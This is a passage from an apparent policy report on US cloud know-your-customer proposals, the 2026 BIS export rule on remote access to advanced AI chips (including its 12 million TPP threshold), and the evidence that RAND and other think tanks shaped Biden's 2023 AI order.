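Dropping the AI reports should pass that test, since BSA and the Chamber of Commerce had both asked BIS to deal with AI separately. A narrower definition of infrastructure as a service should pass too, because many commenters had asked for one. BIS would take a greater risk if it required every American to provide the same details as foreigners, because it had specifically proposed not to.

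The age of the evidence is a bigger problem. The comments are more than two and a half years old, and the cloud market has changed a great deal since then. The Treasury's ownership reports also no longer cover American companies. A court could strike down a rule that relied on outdated facts. BIS could reduce that risk by publishing its revised draft and a new cost estimate for a short round of comments, but this would add several months.

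BIS would then have to send the final version to the White House. If BIS still estimated the cost at more than $100 million a year, the rule would probably count as "major" and normally could not take effect until at least 60 days after publication. Congress could also vote to overturn it.

If BIS skipped the extra comments and sent a final rule for review in early January 2027, and the review took the normal maximum of 90 days, BIS could publish the rule in early April. Providers expected to have up to a year to comply, so some might not start checking customers until April 2028. But the 2021 order lets the Secretary use the special measures 180 days after the final identity rules, so Commerce could ban a foreign reseller in early October 2027, six months before American providers had to start checking their customers.

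Reviving the AI reports would be harder. Trump or a later president would have to sign a new order, or Congress would have to pass a law. An order could rely on the same cyber emergency as before, without a new declaration. But BIS would almost certainly need a new proposal, because it had taken its definition of the AI models from Biden's order and had never settled the technical thresholds. It would also have to decide how providers could report on their customers without violating the Stored Communications Act.

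## How do export controls reach customers who rent AI chips remotely?

Since 19 November 2026, US export controls have required a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows the data centre will provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Because the requirement depends on who rents the chips, data centres have to find out who their customers are and who owns them. BIS never finalised the identity rule it proposed in 2024, so this licence requirement is the closest thing to a general KYC duty now in force for rented AI chips.

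### Why renting a chip was not an export

Export controls traditionally cover equipment, software and technical information that cross a border, but a customer in Shenzhen can rent a chip that stays in Singapore. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also concluded that a foreigner could use a program on an American server without a licence, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

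These opinions mattered much more after October 2022, when BIS restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, because Chinese companies could still rent the chips remotely. Some older restrictions still applied, for example to Americans who knowingly helped a foreign military intelligence agency.

### Attempts to close the gap

BIS raised the problem in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the October rule that tightened its chip restrictions, and asked the public how it should treat IaaS. Heim and Egan replied with their plan to measure large customers' use.

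In its last week, the Biden administration went further with *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required licences for AI chips worldwide, with few limits for close allies and caps for most other countries. It would also have controlled the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. Both measures would have affected rentals indirectly. The caps would have left fewer chips in third countries for Chinese companies to rent, and the control on weights might have stopped a customer from taking home a model it had trained abroad.

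BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A planned replacement reached the White House for review on 26 February 2026, but BIS withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

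When BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule, it also published guidance warning that a company might already need a licence to supply chips to a data centre if it knew the data centre would use them to train a model for a Chinese party, and that the model was for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Ordinary commercial rentals were still legal.

BIS also listed warning signs for companies that sell chips. A seller should be suspicious if a customer had bought no such chips before October 2022, or if a data centre's operator could not confirm that it had the power and cooling to run them. Sellers were also advised to find out where a customer's parent company had its headquarters. Most of these signs point to smuggling. For example, chips sold for a building without enough electricity will probably end up somewhere else. The signs are less useful against a real data centre that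 openly rents to a Chinese company.

The Remote Access Security Act would cover the rental itself by adding remote access to the activities that BIS can control. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but it does not appear to have become law. If it is not enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire and have to be reintroduced. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 and expired in the same way.

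### Checks on who rents chips inside China

BIS had meanwhile begun to require customer checks for some chips sold to China itself. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, it agreed to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. Previously it had presumed that it would refuse. The Chinese buyer might rent the chips to others, so the American seller has to give BIS:

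- a description of the buyer's KYC procedures for keeping out forbidden users, such as armed forces and companies on the Entity List;
- a list of intended remote customers located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or with an ultimate parent company there;
- an assurance that nobody will transfer model weights trained on the chips to users whom the application did not name, unless BIS agrees.

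This goes further in one respect than the 2024 proposal, under which providers would not have disclosed ordinary customers' names, but it relies on one Chinese company to vet others.

The regulation is also weaker than its introduction suggests. BIS says there that the buyer will "employ rigorous" KYC procedures, but the regulation only requires the seller to obtain and submit a description of them. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year and 28.3 extra hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes per application, which is very little time to investigate a data centre's customers.

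This meant that a company that rented H200s in Shanghai would appear on a list in Washington, while one that rented more powerful chips in Malaysia would not. On 31 May, BIS confirmed that selling advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent required a licence, wherever the subsidiary was, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). The statement was about buying chips, and the same subsidiary could still rent them.

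### What the November 2026 rule covers

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of this gap without treating a rental as an export. Shipping a chip abroad is clearly an export, and BIS can require a licence for it because of how somebody will use the chip. (The rule says "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", following an executive order on terminology.)

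A supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data centre providing "a significant volume of computing power" to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China and Iran.

BIS will decide each application case by case. This is more lenient than its January policy of refusing, by default, applications to sell chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. The difference may reflect Egan and Heim's argument that a provider can cut off a renter, whereas a seller cannot recall a chip, although BIS does not give this as a reason.

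#### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure that BIS uses to rate AI chips. In simplified form, it multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length of the numbers it works with:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. It works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but those are half as long, so the result is the same. This avoids the ambiguity about precision in President Biden's 2023 order. The threshold is therefore equivalent to:

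12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

For a newer Blackwell chip that performs 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, TPP is 36,000, and the threshold falls to about 333 chips.

This is far below the roughly 100,000 H100s a cluster needed to count under Biden's order. At 40 percent of full speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. But they are still enough to train a large model. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in about 2.8 million hours of chip time on the H800, a version of the H100 made for China. On 760 of those chips, the same training would have taken about five months.

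TPP measures speed rather than total operations, so a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s for years and stay below the threshold. BIS chose a measure of speed partly because it wanted to limit the running of advanced models as well as their training. It made an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops or posts on social media. This exception could be hard to police, because a social media company might rent 5,000 chips to recommend videos and then use some of them to train a language model.

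#### Linked data centres

An operator has to add together the chips in "linked data centers", so splitting its Chinese customers' chips between two buildings is not enough to avoid the threshold. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a customer rents 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Jakarta from an operator that runs both sites as one system, the total is 12.6 million TPP and the rule applies.

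It is less clear what happens when competitors own the sites and only the customer connects them. To stay below the threshold at every site, Tencent would have to spread the 15,000 Blackwell chips it agreed to rent in Japan across at least 46 unlinked data centres. Training one large model that way would be extremely awkward, and connecting the sites closely enough to do it might make them "linked".

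It is also unclear whether an operator must combine the computing power it provides to different Chinese customers. BIS refers to computing power provided to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster writes of "companies". If the operator must combine them, a hundred customers renting eight H100s each would put it over the threshold, although none would come close alone. The firm recommends that companies address the threshold and the method of adding up computing power in their comments to BIS.

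#### Chips already abroad

The rule also applies when a chip's use changes after it has left the United States. If a data centre in Osaka bought its chips for Japanese customers and later wants to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, it needs a licence first. It needs one even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. It also needs one if a Japanese company built the chips into its own servers, because BIS does not allow the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content.

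This part of the rule comes closest to regulating the rental itself, because the chip stays in the same rack and only the customer changes. US export rules already treat a change of use within a foreign country as a kind of transfer, so BIS had some basis for this provision.

Data centres that served such customers before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, and applying by then is apparently not enough. BIS says those that continue without a licence will "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a company that needs new chips every few years, but less so for an operator that already has all the chips it wants.

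#### Five more countries

Separately, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning chips sent there may end up with somebody else. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports on the shipments. Stan (2026) says in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that these reports are monthly.

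The exemption favours American cloud companies over local ones. A Malaysian operator has to wait for a licence to buy the same chips that an American competitor can install in Malaysia after some paperwork. The American company would still have to consider the remote-access rule before renting them to a Chinese customer.

### Megaspeed and the criticism of the rule

According to Stan, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before BIS published the rule, after he admitted an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore company Megaspeed. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cited reports that Alice Huang had helped arrange $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. A headline in The Information put the resulting sales to China at more than $7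 billion. These are press reports of suspicions, and the two figures may not measure the same thing.

Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal, and Bloomberg also linked the two, according to Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Officials had started work on remote access before the scandal, though it may well have affected the timing. Wang (2026), in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*, reported on 31 August that restrictions might expand to remote use. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* had also reported that a small group in the administration was working on the problem. If the suspicions about Megaspeed are right, the licences for Singapore and the four other countries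 address its case more directly than the limits on renting do.

Officials at Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule's text and directed the work, according to BIS's own announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." This matters because BIS employs the specialists who understand how chip licences work, and they would normally catch some of the kinds of ambiguity found in the rule.

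BIS issued the rule without showing the public a draft, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it skip the notice and comment that most regulations need. The rule took effect immediately, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Congress also exempted decisions under this act from most of the ordinary grounds for challenging regulations in court. BIS could not skip notice and comment for the identity rule it proposed in 2024, which may help explain why only the newer rule is in force.

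In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the new rule for closing "loopholes China has been exploiting for years". The word "loopholes" normally implies that the law allowed the practice. But Morrison Foerster reports that the rule also contains "contestable" assertions about the legal status of data centres that served Chinese companies before November. Any claim that ordinary commercial rentals were already illegal would be hard to reconcile with BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014.

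### How a chip licence becomes an identity check

Suppose Veldhost, the invented Dutch reseller from earlier sections, builds its own data centre in Rotterdam and orders 4,000 H100s. It plans to rent 1,000 of them to Halden Analytics, the invented French firm. Those 1,000 H100s total 15.8 million TPP, which is over the threshold, so the supplier has to know whether Halden is Chinese before it ships the chips.

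BIS requires chip exporters and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in China or the other listed countries. The supplier will therefore ask Veldhost about this, and Veldhost will have to ask Halden. Exporters and data centres cannot avoid the requirement by staying ignorant, because export law defines "knowledge" as broadly as the 2024 proposal did.

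Veldhost finds that Claire Morel owns 30 percent of Halden and that four investors, including a fund in Shanghai, own 17.5 percent each. Veldhost should record this, but a minority stake does not by itself make the fund Halden's parent, so nobody needs a licence. A year later, a Shenzhen company buys out all four investors and owns 70 percent. Halden is still a French firm with the same staff and the same contract, but its parent is now Chinese. Veldhost has to get a licence or cut Halden to fewer than about 760 chips, and it will know this only if it has kept checking who owns Halden.

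The licence therefore leads to all four KYC duties. Veldhost has to identify Halden, verify who owns it, monitor changes in its ownership and in the number of chips it rents, and act when the two together cross the threshold. It has much less reason to examine what Halden does with the chips, unless Halden says they are for a recommender system.

### The 2024 proposal and the 2026 rule compared

The two rules are aimed at different people, although BIS issued both:

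| | 2024 proposed rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | American cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Chip suppliers, and data centres outside the United States |
| Who is checked | Every foreign customer and its beneficial owners | Customers that may have headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country |
| Trigger | Opening an account of any size | More than 12,000,000 TPP, about 760 H100s |
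| Data kept | Name, address, owners, payment details and access logs, for two years after the account ends | Evidence of ownership and headquarters, under export rules that normally require five years |
| Reporting | Yearly certification, plus reports on large AI training runs | Licence applications, plus monthly reports on exempt shipments to the five added countries |
| Sanction | Civil and criminal penalties; loss of the American provider's service for resellers | Civil and criminal penalties; loss of access to new chips |
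| Legal basis | International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the 2021 executive order | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 |
| Status | Never finalized | In force since 19 November 2026 |

The 2026 rule covers large rentals that the 2024 proposal would have missed. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia come to about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold, and Tencent's 15,000 in Japan come to 540 million. The 2024 proposal would not have applied to either rental if the provider was a foreign company using its own data centre. The 2026 rule applies because the chips are subject to American export controls, regardless of who owns the data centre.

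The licence requirement does not address the foreign hackers who prompted the 2021 order, since they can steal passwords without AI chips and may well come from a country that is not under an arms embargo. Shenzhen University's $28,000 account with Amazon would probably also have been too small to need a licence. A French laboratory could perform 10²⁶ operations on rented chips without anyone having to report it to the US government, because the requirement depends on the customer's nationality, not on the model.

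Rentals of chips located in the United States are the largest remaining gap in the controls. BIS describes its aim as controlling American computing power "located in foreign data centers", and a chip an American company installs in Virginia is never exported. A Chinese company could apparently rent 5,000 chips there without a licence, as long as the provider had no reason to suspect a military or other forbidden use. The 2024 proposal would have made the provider identify that customer, and the Remote Access Security Act would let BIS decide whether the customer could rent the chips.

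## How much did think tanks shape the policy?

RAND, an American research organisation, probably shaped the AI training provisions of President Biden's 2023 order, and it acknowledges recommending some of them. Egan and Heim's published paper cannot have been the source of the order's cloud reporting requirement, because a journalist described a draft of that requirement four weeks before the paper appeared. The identity checks came from President Trump's 2021 order and owe little to AI researchers. There is no direct evidence that think tanks shaped the export rules of 2025 and 2026, although some of the arguments are similar.

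A recommendation that resembles a later rule is weak evidence of influence, because officials may have had the same idea or heard it from somebody else. An email, a draft, a meeting record or an official's account of where a clause came from would be much stronger evidence. Distinctive details also help, since many people could suggest checking large customers but fewer would pick the same number of operations as the threshold. A paper published after the rule was written can be ruled out as a source, but an earlier date doesn't prove that anyone read it. Jobs and grants show only who had an opportunity to influence policy.

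A link is documented if records or the people involved confirm it, plausible if it fits the facts but another explanation does too, and unsupported if no specific evidence supports it.

### Did the paper come too late?

Egan and Heim published their paper on 20 October 2023, and Biden signed Executive Order 14110 ten days later. But the news site Semafor had already reported the main idea on 22 September, in *White House could force cloud companies to disclose AI customers* (Matsakis, 2023). People familiar with the unfinished order told Matsakis that it might make cloud companies report customers who bought more than a certain amount of computing power.

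The leak shows that the basic idea came before the paper, but not whether the details did. Matsakis gave no threshold or legal basis, and described foreign threats as the main concern without reporting that Americans would be exempt. Officials had another 38 days to change the text.

Egan and Heim suggested combining Trump's 2021 identity checks with stricter ones for large AI customers, and Biden's order later joined the two subjects. But the White House hardly needed outsiders to point out the connection, because its budget office had been reviewing Commerce's draft rule under the 2021 order since August. Egan and Heim also wrote that the rule's exact form was unclear, which suggests they had not seen the draft.

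Their ideas could have reached officials before publication. Heim had signed the British statement of early 2023, in which Whittlestone and colleagues proposed both KYC for very large amounts of compute and reports on training runs above a very high threshold. No known email, meeting or official statement connects either document to the order, so the claim that the paper influenced it is unsupported. It is plausible that the wider discussion had some influence.

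Egan and Heim credited Microsoft and earlier researchers with the idea, and in December 2023 told BIS that their scheme would build on what the order already required.

Matsakis thought the provision would be a win for OpenAI and RAND, which had both advocated something similar. Whittlestone and colleagues noted in early 2023 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that governments should have "insight about training runs above a certain scale".

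In July, another think tank, CNAS (2023), recommended directly to the White House science office that data centres investigate users who accessed large amounts of compute. The effect of this recommendation is not documented.

Researchers who wrote about compute were not the only outsiders with access to the White House. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who led its work on AI strategy, had met the technology critic Tristan Harris and two colleagues that spring, according to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*. Nothing connects that meeting to the cloud provisions.

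### What did RAND contribute?

RAND's president, Jason Matheny, worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House until June 2022. On 19 April 2023, he told a Senate subcommittee that the government should use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models (Matheny 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*). Biden's order used the same act to require reports on all three.

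Matheny's example of a large training run in April was 10²⁷ "bit operations". In June, Matheny (2023), in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, gave a House committee the figure of 10²⁶ operations, which the order later adopted. The two are probably about the same size, because AI chips usually train models with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers:

10²⁶ operations × 8 to 16 bits ≈ 0.8 to 1.6 × 10²⁷ bit operations

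RAND therefore seems to have had roughly this threshold in mind six months before the order.

Biden's policy on cloud companies matched Matheny's proposal less closely. Matheny wanted the government to put know-your-customer requirements in its own contracts with cloud providers, which would then have to screen every customer before that customer trained a large model. Biden instead told Commerce to write a regulation that covered only foreign customers.

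Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had also worked in the Biden White House, came closer to proposing a general duty. His testimony of 19 September, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), recommended KYC checks on anyone who might be using a large cluster to train a powerful model. He testified three days before the Semafor report, so the testimony itself is unlikely to have inspired the draft.

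But Alstott had been promoting a plan for months. On the day of Matheny's April testimony, Alstott emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations, and said about 40 congressional staff had seen it. Politico obtained the email for *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published on 13 October 2023. Alstott asked the recipients to keep the document off the public internet. A RAND spokesperson confirmed the email and explained that the proposal was not yet final.

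In December, Politico reported that RAND had helped write Biden's order. In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, a Politico newsletter, Schreckinger (2023) wrote that a colleague had found RAND's "fingerprints" on it. *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (DailyAI, 2023) covered the same investigation and emphasized the order's reporting requirements.

In a 2024 letter asking RAND for documents, Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order. Citing Politico, Cruz added that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4, which required reports from developers and cloud providers.

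RAND described a smaller role for itself. According to Cruz's letter, a spokesperson said RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. These statements are consistent with Politico's account if other RAND staff did the work.

According to Liberty Nation, a conservative website, an AI researcher told Politico that RAND had become an "influence operation" because it was the first to recommend key provisions, instead of helping officials carry out their own priorities. Governments often ask outside experts for draft text, and RAND might have only made an existing plan workable. But the spokesperson's phrase "initial recommendations" suggests that RAND raised at least some of the ideas first, so it does little to rebut the criticism.

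RAND's contribution to the order is therefore documented. It is plausible but unproven that RAND wrote particular sentences in it, because Cruz did not reproduce a RAND draft to compare with the final text.

Cruz also overstated the match by writing that the order captured all six of Alstott's September recommendations. Alstott wanted an independent assessment of whether each frontier model threatened national security, and suggested holding back unsafe models, but the order required developers only to report their own test results. Alstott would have required developers to protect their models from theft, whereas the order made them describe their protections. Alstott's example of a cluster large enough to report had more than 10,000 advanced chips, while the order's threshold was equivalent to about 100,000 Nvidia H100s. If RAND did supply the first version of section 4, officials seem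 to have weakened it.

### Comparing the proposals with the order

The features of the order and the 2024 draft rule have quite different histories:

| Feature | Who proposed it earlier | Other plausible sources | Influence of AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on foreign cloud customers | Trump, in the 2021 order | Bank rules and the security agencies | Unsupported |
| Developers' reports on their own training, under the Defense Production Act | RAND | OpenAI, and Commerce's existing power to survey industry | Plausible |
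| Threshold of 10²⁶ operations | RAND | Government scientists looking for a round number above existing models | Plausible |
| Reports on large computing clusters | RAND | Microsoft's plan to license AI data centres | Plausible |
| Cloud providers' reports on large training runs | Whittlestone and colleagues in part, Microsoft, RAND in part | Banks' reports on suspicious customers | Plausible |
| Cloud reports on foreign customers only | None of these researchers | The 2021 order and the limits of IEEPA | Unsupported |
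| Focus on models that could help with cyberattacks | None of these researchers | The 2015 emergency over cyberattacks | Unsupported |
| Checks by foreign resellers | Trump identified the problem in 2021 | Investigators' complaints about resellers | Unsupported |
| Beneficial owners, in the draft rule | Egan and Heim | Treasury's ownership rules | Plausible |

The training reports and the compute threshold must have come from the debate about AI, because neither the 2021 order nor the bank rules had anything like them. But companies and government scientists took part in that debate along with think tanks, so nothing in the table can be traced to independent researchers alone. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is the most specific sign of RAND's influence. Egan and Heim had suggested starting at about the level of GPT-4, while RAND's Alstott described 10²⁶ as several times larger than any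 system built by then.

The main alternative explanation, from Tech Policy Press' *Cloud Wars*, is that Biden's order largely extended the identity checks in Trump's 2021 order to foreign resellers. This explains the reseller checks but not the reports on AI training, which Trump's order did not mention.

The government's explanation also fits an origin in the older cybersecurity policy. In the preamble to the draft rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security cited the two executive orders as its authority and wrote that it had adopted many suggestions from the 2021 consultation. This is good evidence that the identity checks came from that policy. The preamble doesn't mention think tanks, but that proves little about their influence, because officials rarely name the think tanks behind an executive order.

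The government left out much of what Egan and Heim wanted. It neither required cloud providers to verify large American customers nor banned companies on the Entity List from renting computing power above the threshold. Their one documented chance to change this was their comment to BIS of 15 December 2023, which asked Commerce to state explicitly that the reports should cover dangerous models with no special cyber abilities. Six weeks later, BIS published a draft that still tied the reports to cyberattacks. The comment concerned a different rule and may have come too late, since the White House was already reviewing the cloud draft.

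### Money and fellowships

Politico's October article is mainly about Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The foundation had long worried that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. It gave CSET $55 million before the centre opened in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, and it also funded CNAS.

In April 2023, RAND received $5.5 million for work on AI risks, and in May it received $10 million for biosecurity. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records another $10.5 million that October, the month of Biden's order. Together these come to $26 million in one year, all of which Matheny could spend as he chose.

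Open Philanthropy also set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon paid AI specialists to work in government and at think tanks. Politico found current or former fellows in the offices of several senators working on AI laws, on two congressional committees, and at the departments of defence, homeland security and state.

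Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico he saw a conflict of interest in letting fellows draft laws that might benefit their funder. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Politico also interviewed Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, who feared that concern about future catastrophes would draw attention away from present harms such as bias, and that licensing would protect the leading companies from competitors.

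Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that the grant to OpenAI was not an investment, and that rules for the most powerful models would burden the richest companies most. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme did not pursue particular policies, choose fellows for their views on AI risk or direct them to particular offices. Politico, however, found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said that the programme would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, and that it valued ideological diversity.

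*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, Fortune, 2023) described the foundation's influence as covert. That is only partly fair. Open Philanthropy published its grants and Horizon listed its fellows online, but Alstott's email shows that some of the lobbying was private.

The fellowships have no demonstrated connection to the cloud rule. Congress did not write either executive order, and Politico's list of agencies includes neither the White House nor the Commerce Department. The order did not create the licences that Alstott had proposed and Raji feared. Anthropic's Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing, so the companies and researchers in this network did not all want the same policy.

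CSET got nearly all its money from Open Philanthropy, yet in 2024 two of its researchers advised Commerce not to require the AI training reports until allies had similar rules. This is the best evidence that the foundation did not dictate policy. Its grants probably increased the number of people working on compute and the attention they received. The stronger claim that Open Philanthropy chose clauses in the order is unsupported.

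### People who changed jobs

Matheny founded CSET, moved to the White House in 2021 and became head of RAND in 2022. In September 2023, a month before the order, he joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. RAND said it had reviewed the appointment for conflicts of interest and that he had no financial stake.

While at the White House, Matheny recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The Examiner obtained the hiring records through a freedom-of-information request. Georgetown University continued to pay Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university every month. Buchanan had professional ties to CSET, but the reimbursement weakens the suggestion that a foundation was paying for a White House official.

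Buchanan told the paper that he had followed all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". Most of Biden's senior AI officials later moved to universities and think tanks, and some joined AI companies, according to Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI Policy Team*.

These moves are documented, and they made it easy for RAND and CSET to reach officials who already knew their work. They also make influence harder to measure, because when a former White House official at RAND recommends something to former colleagues, the idea may have begun inside the government.

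### Did the same ideas reach the export rules?

In December 2023, Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) described the executive order's KYC requirements as an important precursor to export controls on the cloud, according to *Lawmakers Hear Support for Expanding Authority to Control China's Access* (Baksh, 2023). Fist wanted the requirements partly to find out how large the problem of remote access was. Commerce never finished the cloud rule, so officials went on to restrict remote access without that information.

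The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025 included a warning to cloud providers about helping to train certain advanced models for companies with foreign headquarters or parents. BIS added it as the 28th red flag in its existing "Know Your Customer" guidance for exporters. Because export officials already had their own version of KYC, the phrase alone does not show that they took anything from AI researchers. Researchers could still plausibly have influenced the rule, since Buchanan had helped to design Biden's chip controls and BIS had asked the public in 2023 how to treat rented chips.

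BIS's January 2026 rule on chip sales to China relies on the Chinese buyers' own KYC checks (Federal Register, 2026). Heim and Egan told BIS in 2023 that customer checks would make it possible to control remote access, but they were writing about American cloud companies, so it is at most plausible that their advice influenced the rule.

The November 2026 rule combines a computing-power threshold with customer checks, as Egan and Heim proposed. But it covers any company with a Chinese parent, whereas they wanted to restrict only organisations on the Entity List.

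Nobody has publicly connected a think tank to the drafting, which Treasury and the National Security Council directed. Congress is a better-documented source of pressure. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that Representative Michael Lawler introduced the House bill on remote access in 2025 and that many lawmakers considered the existing controls too weak.
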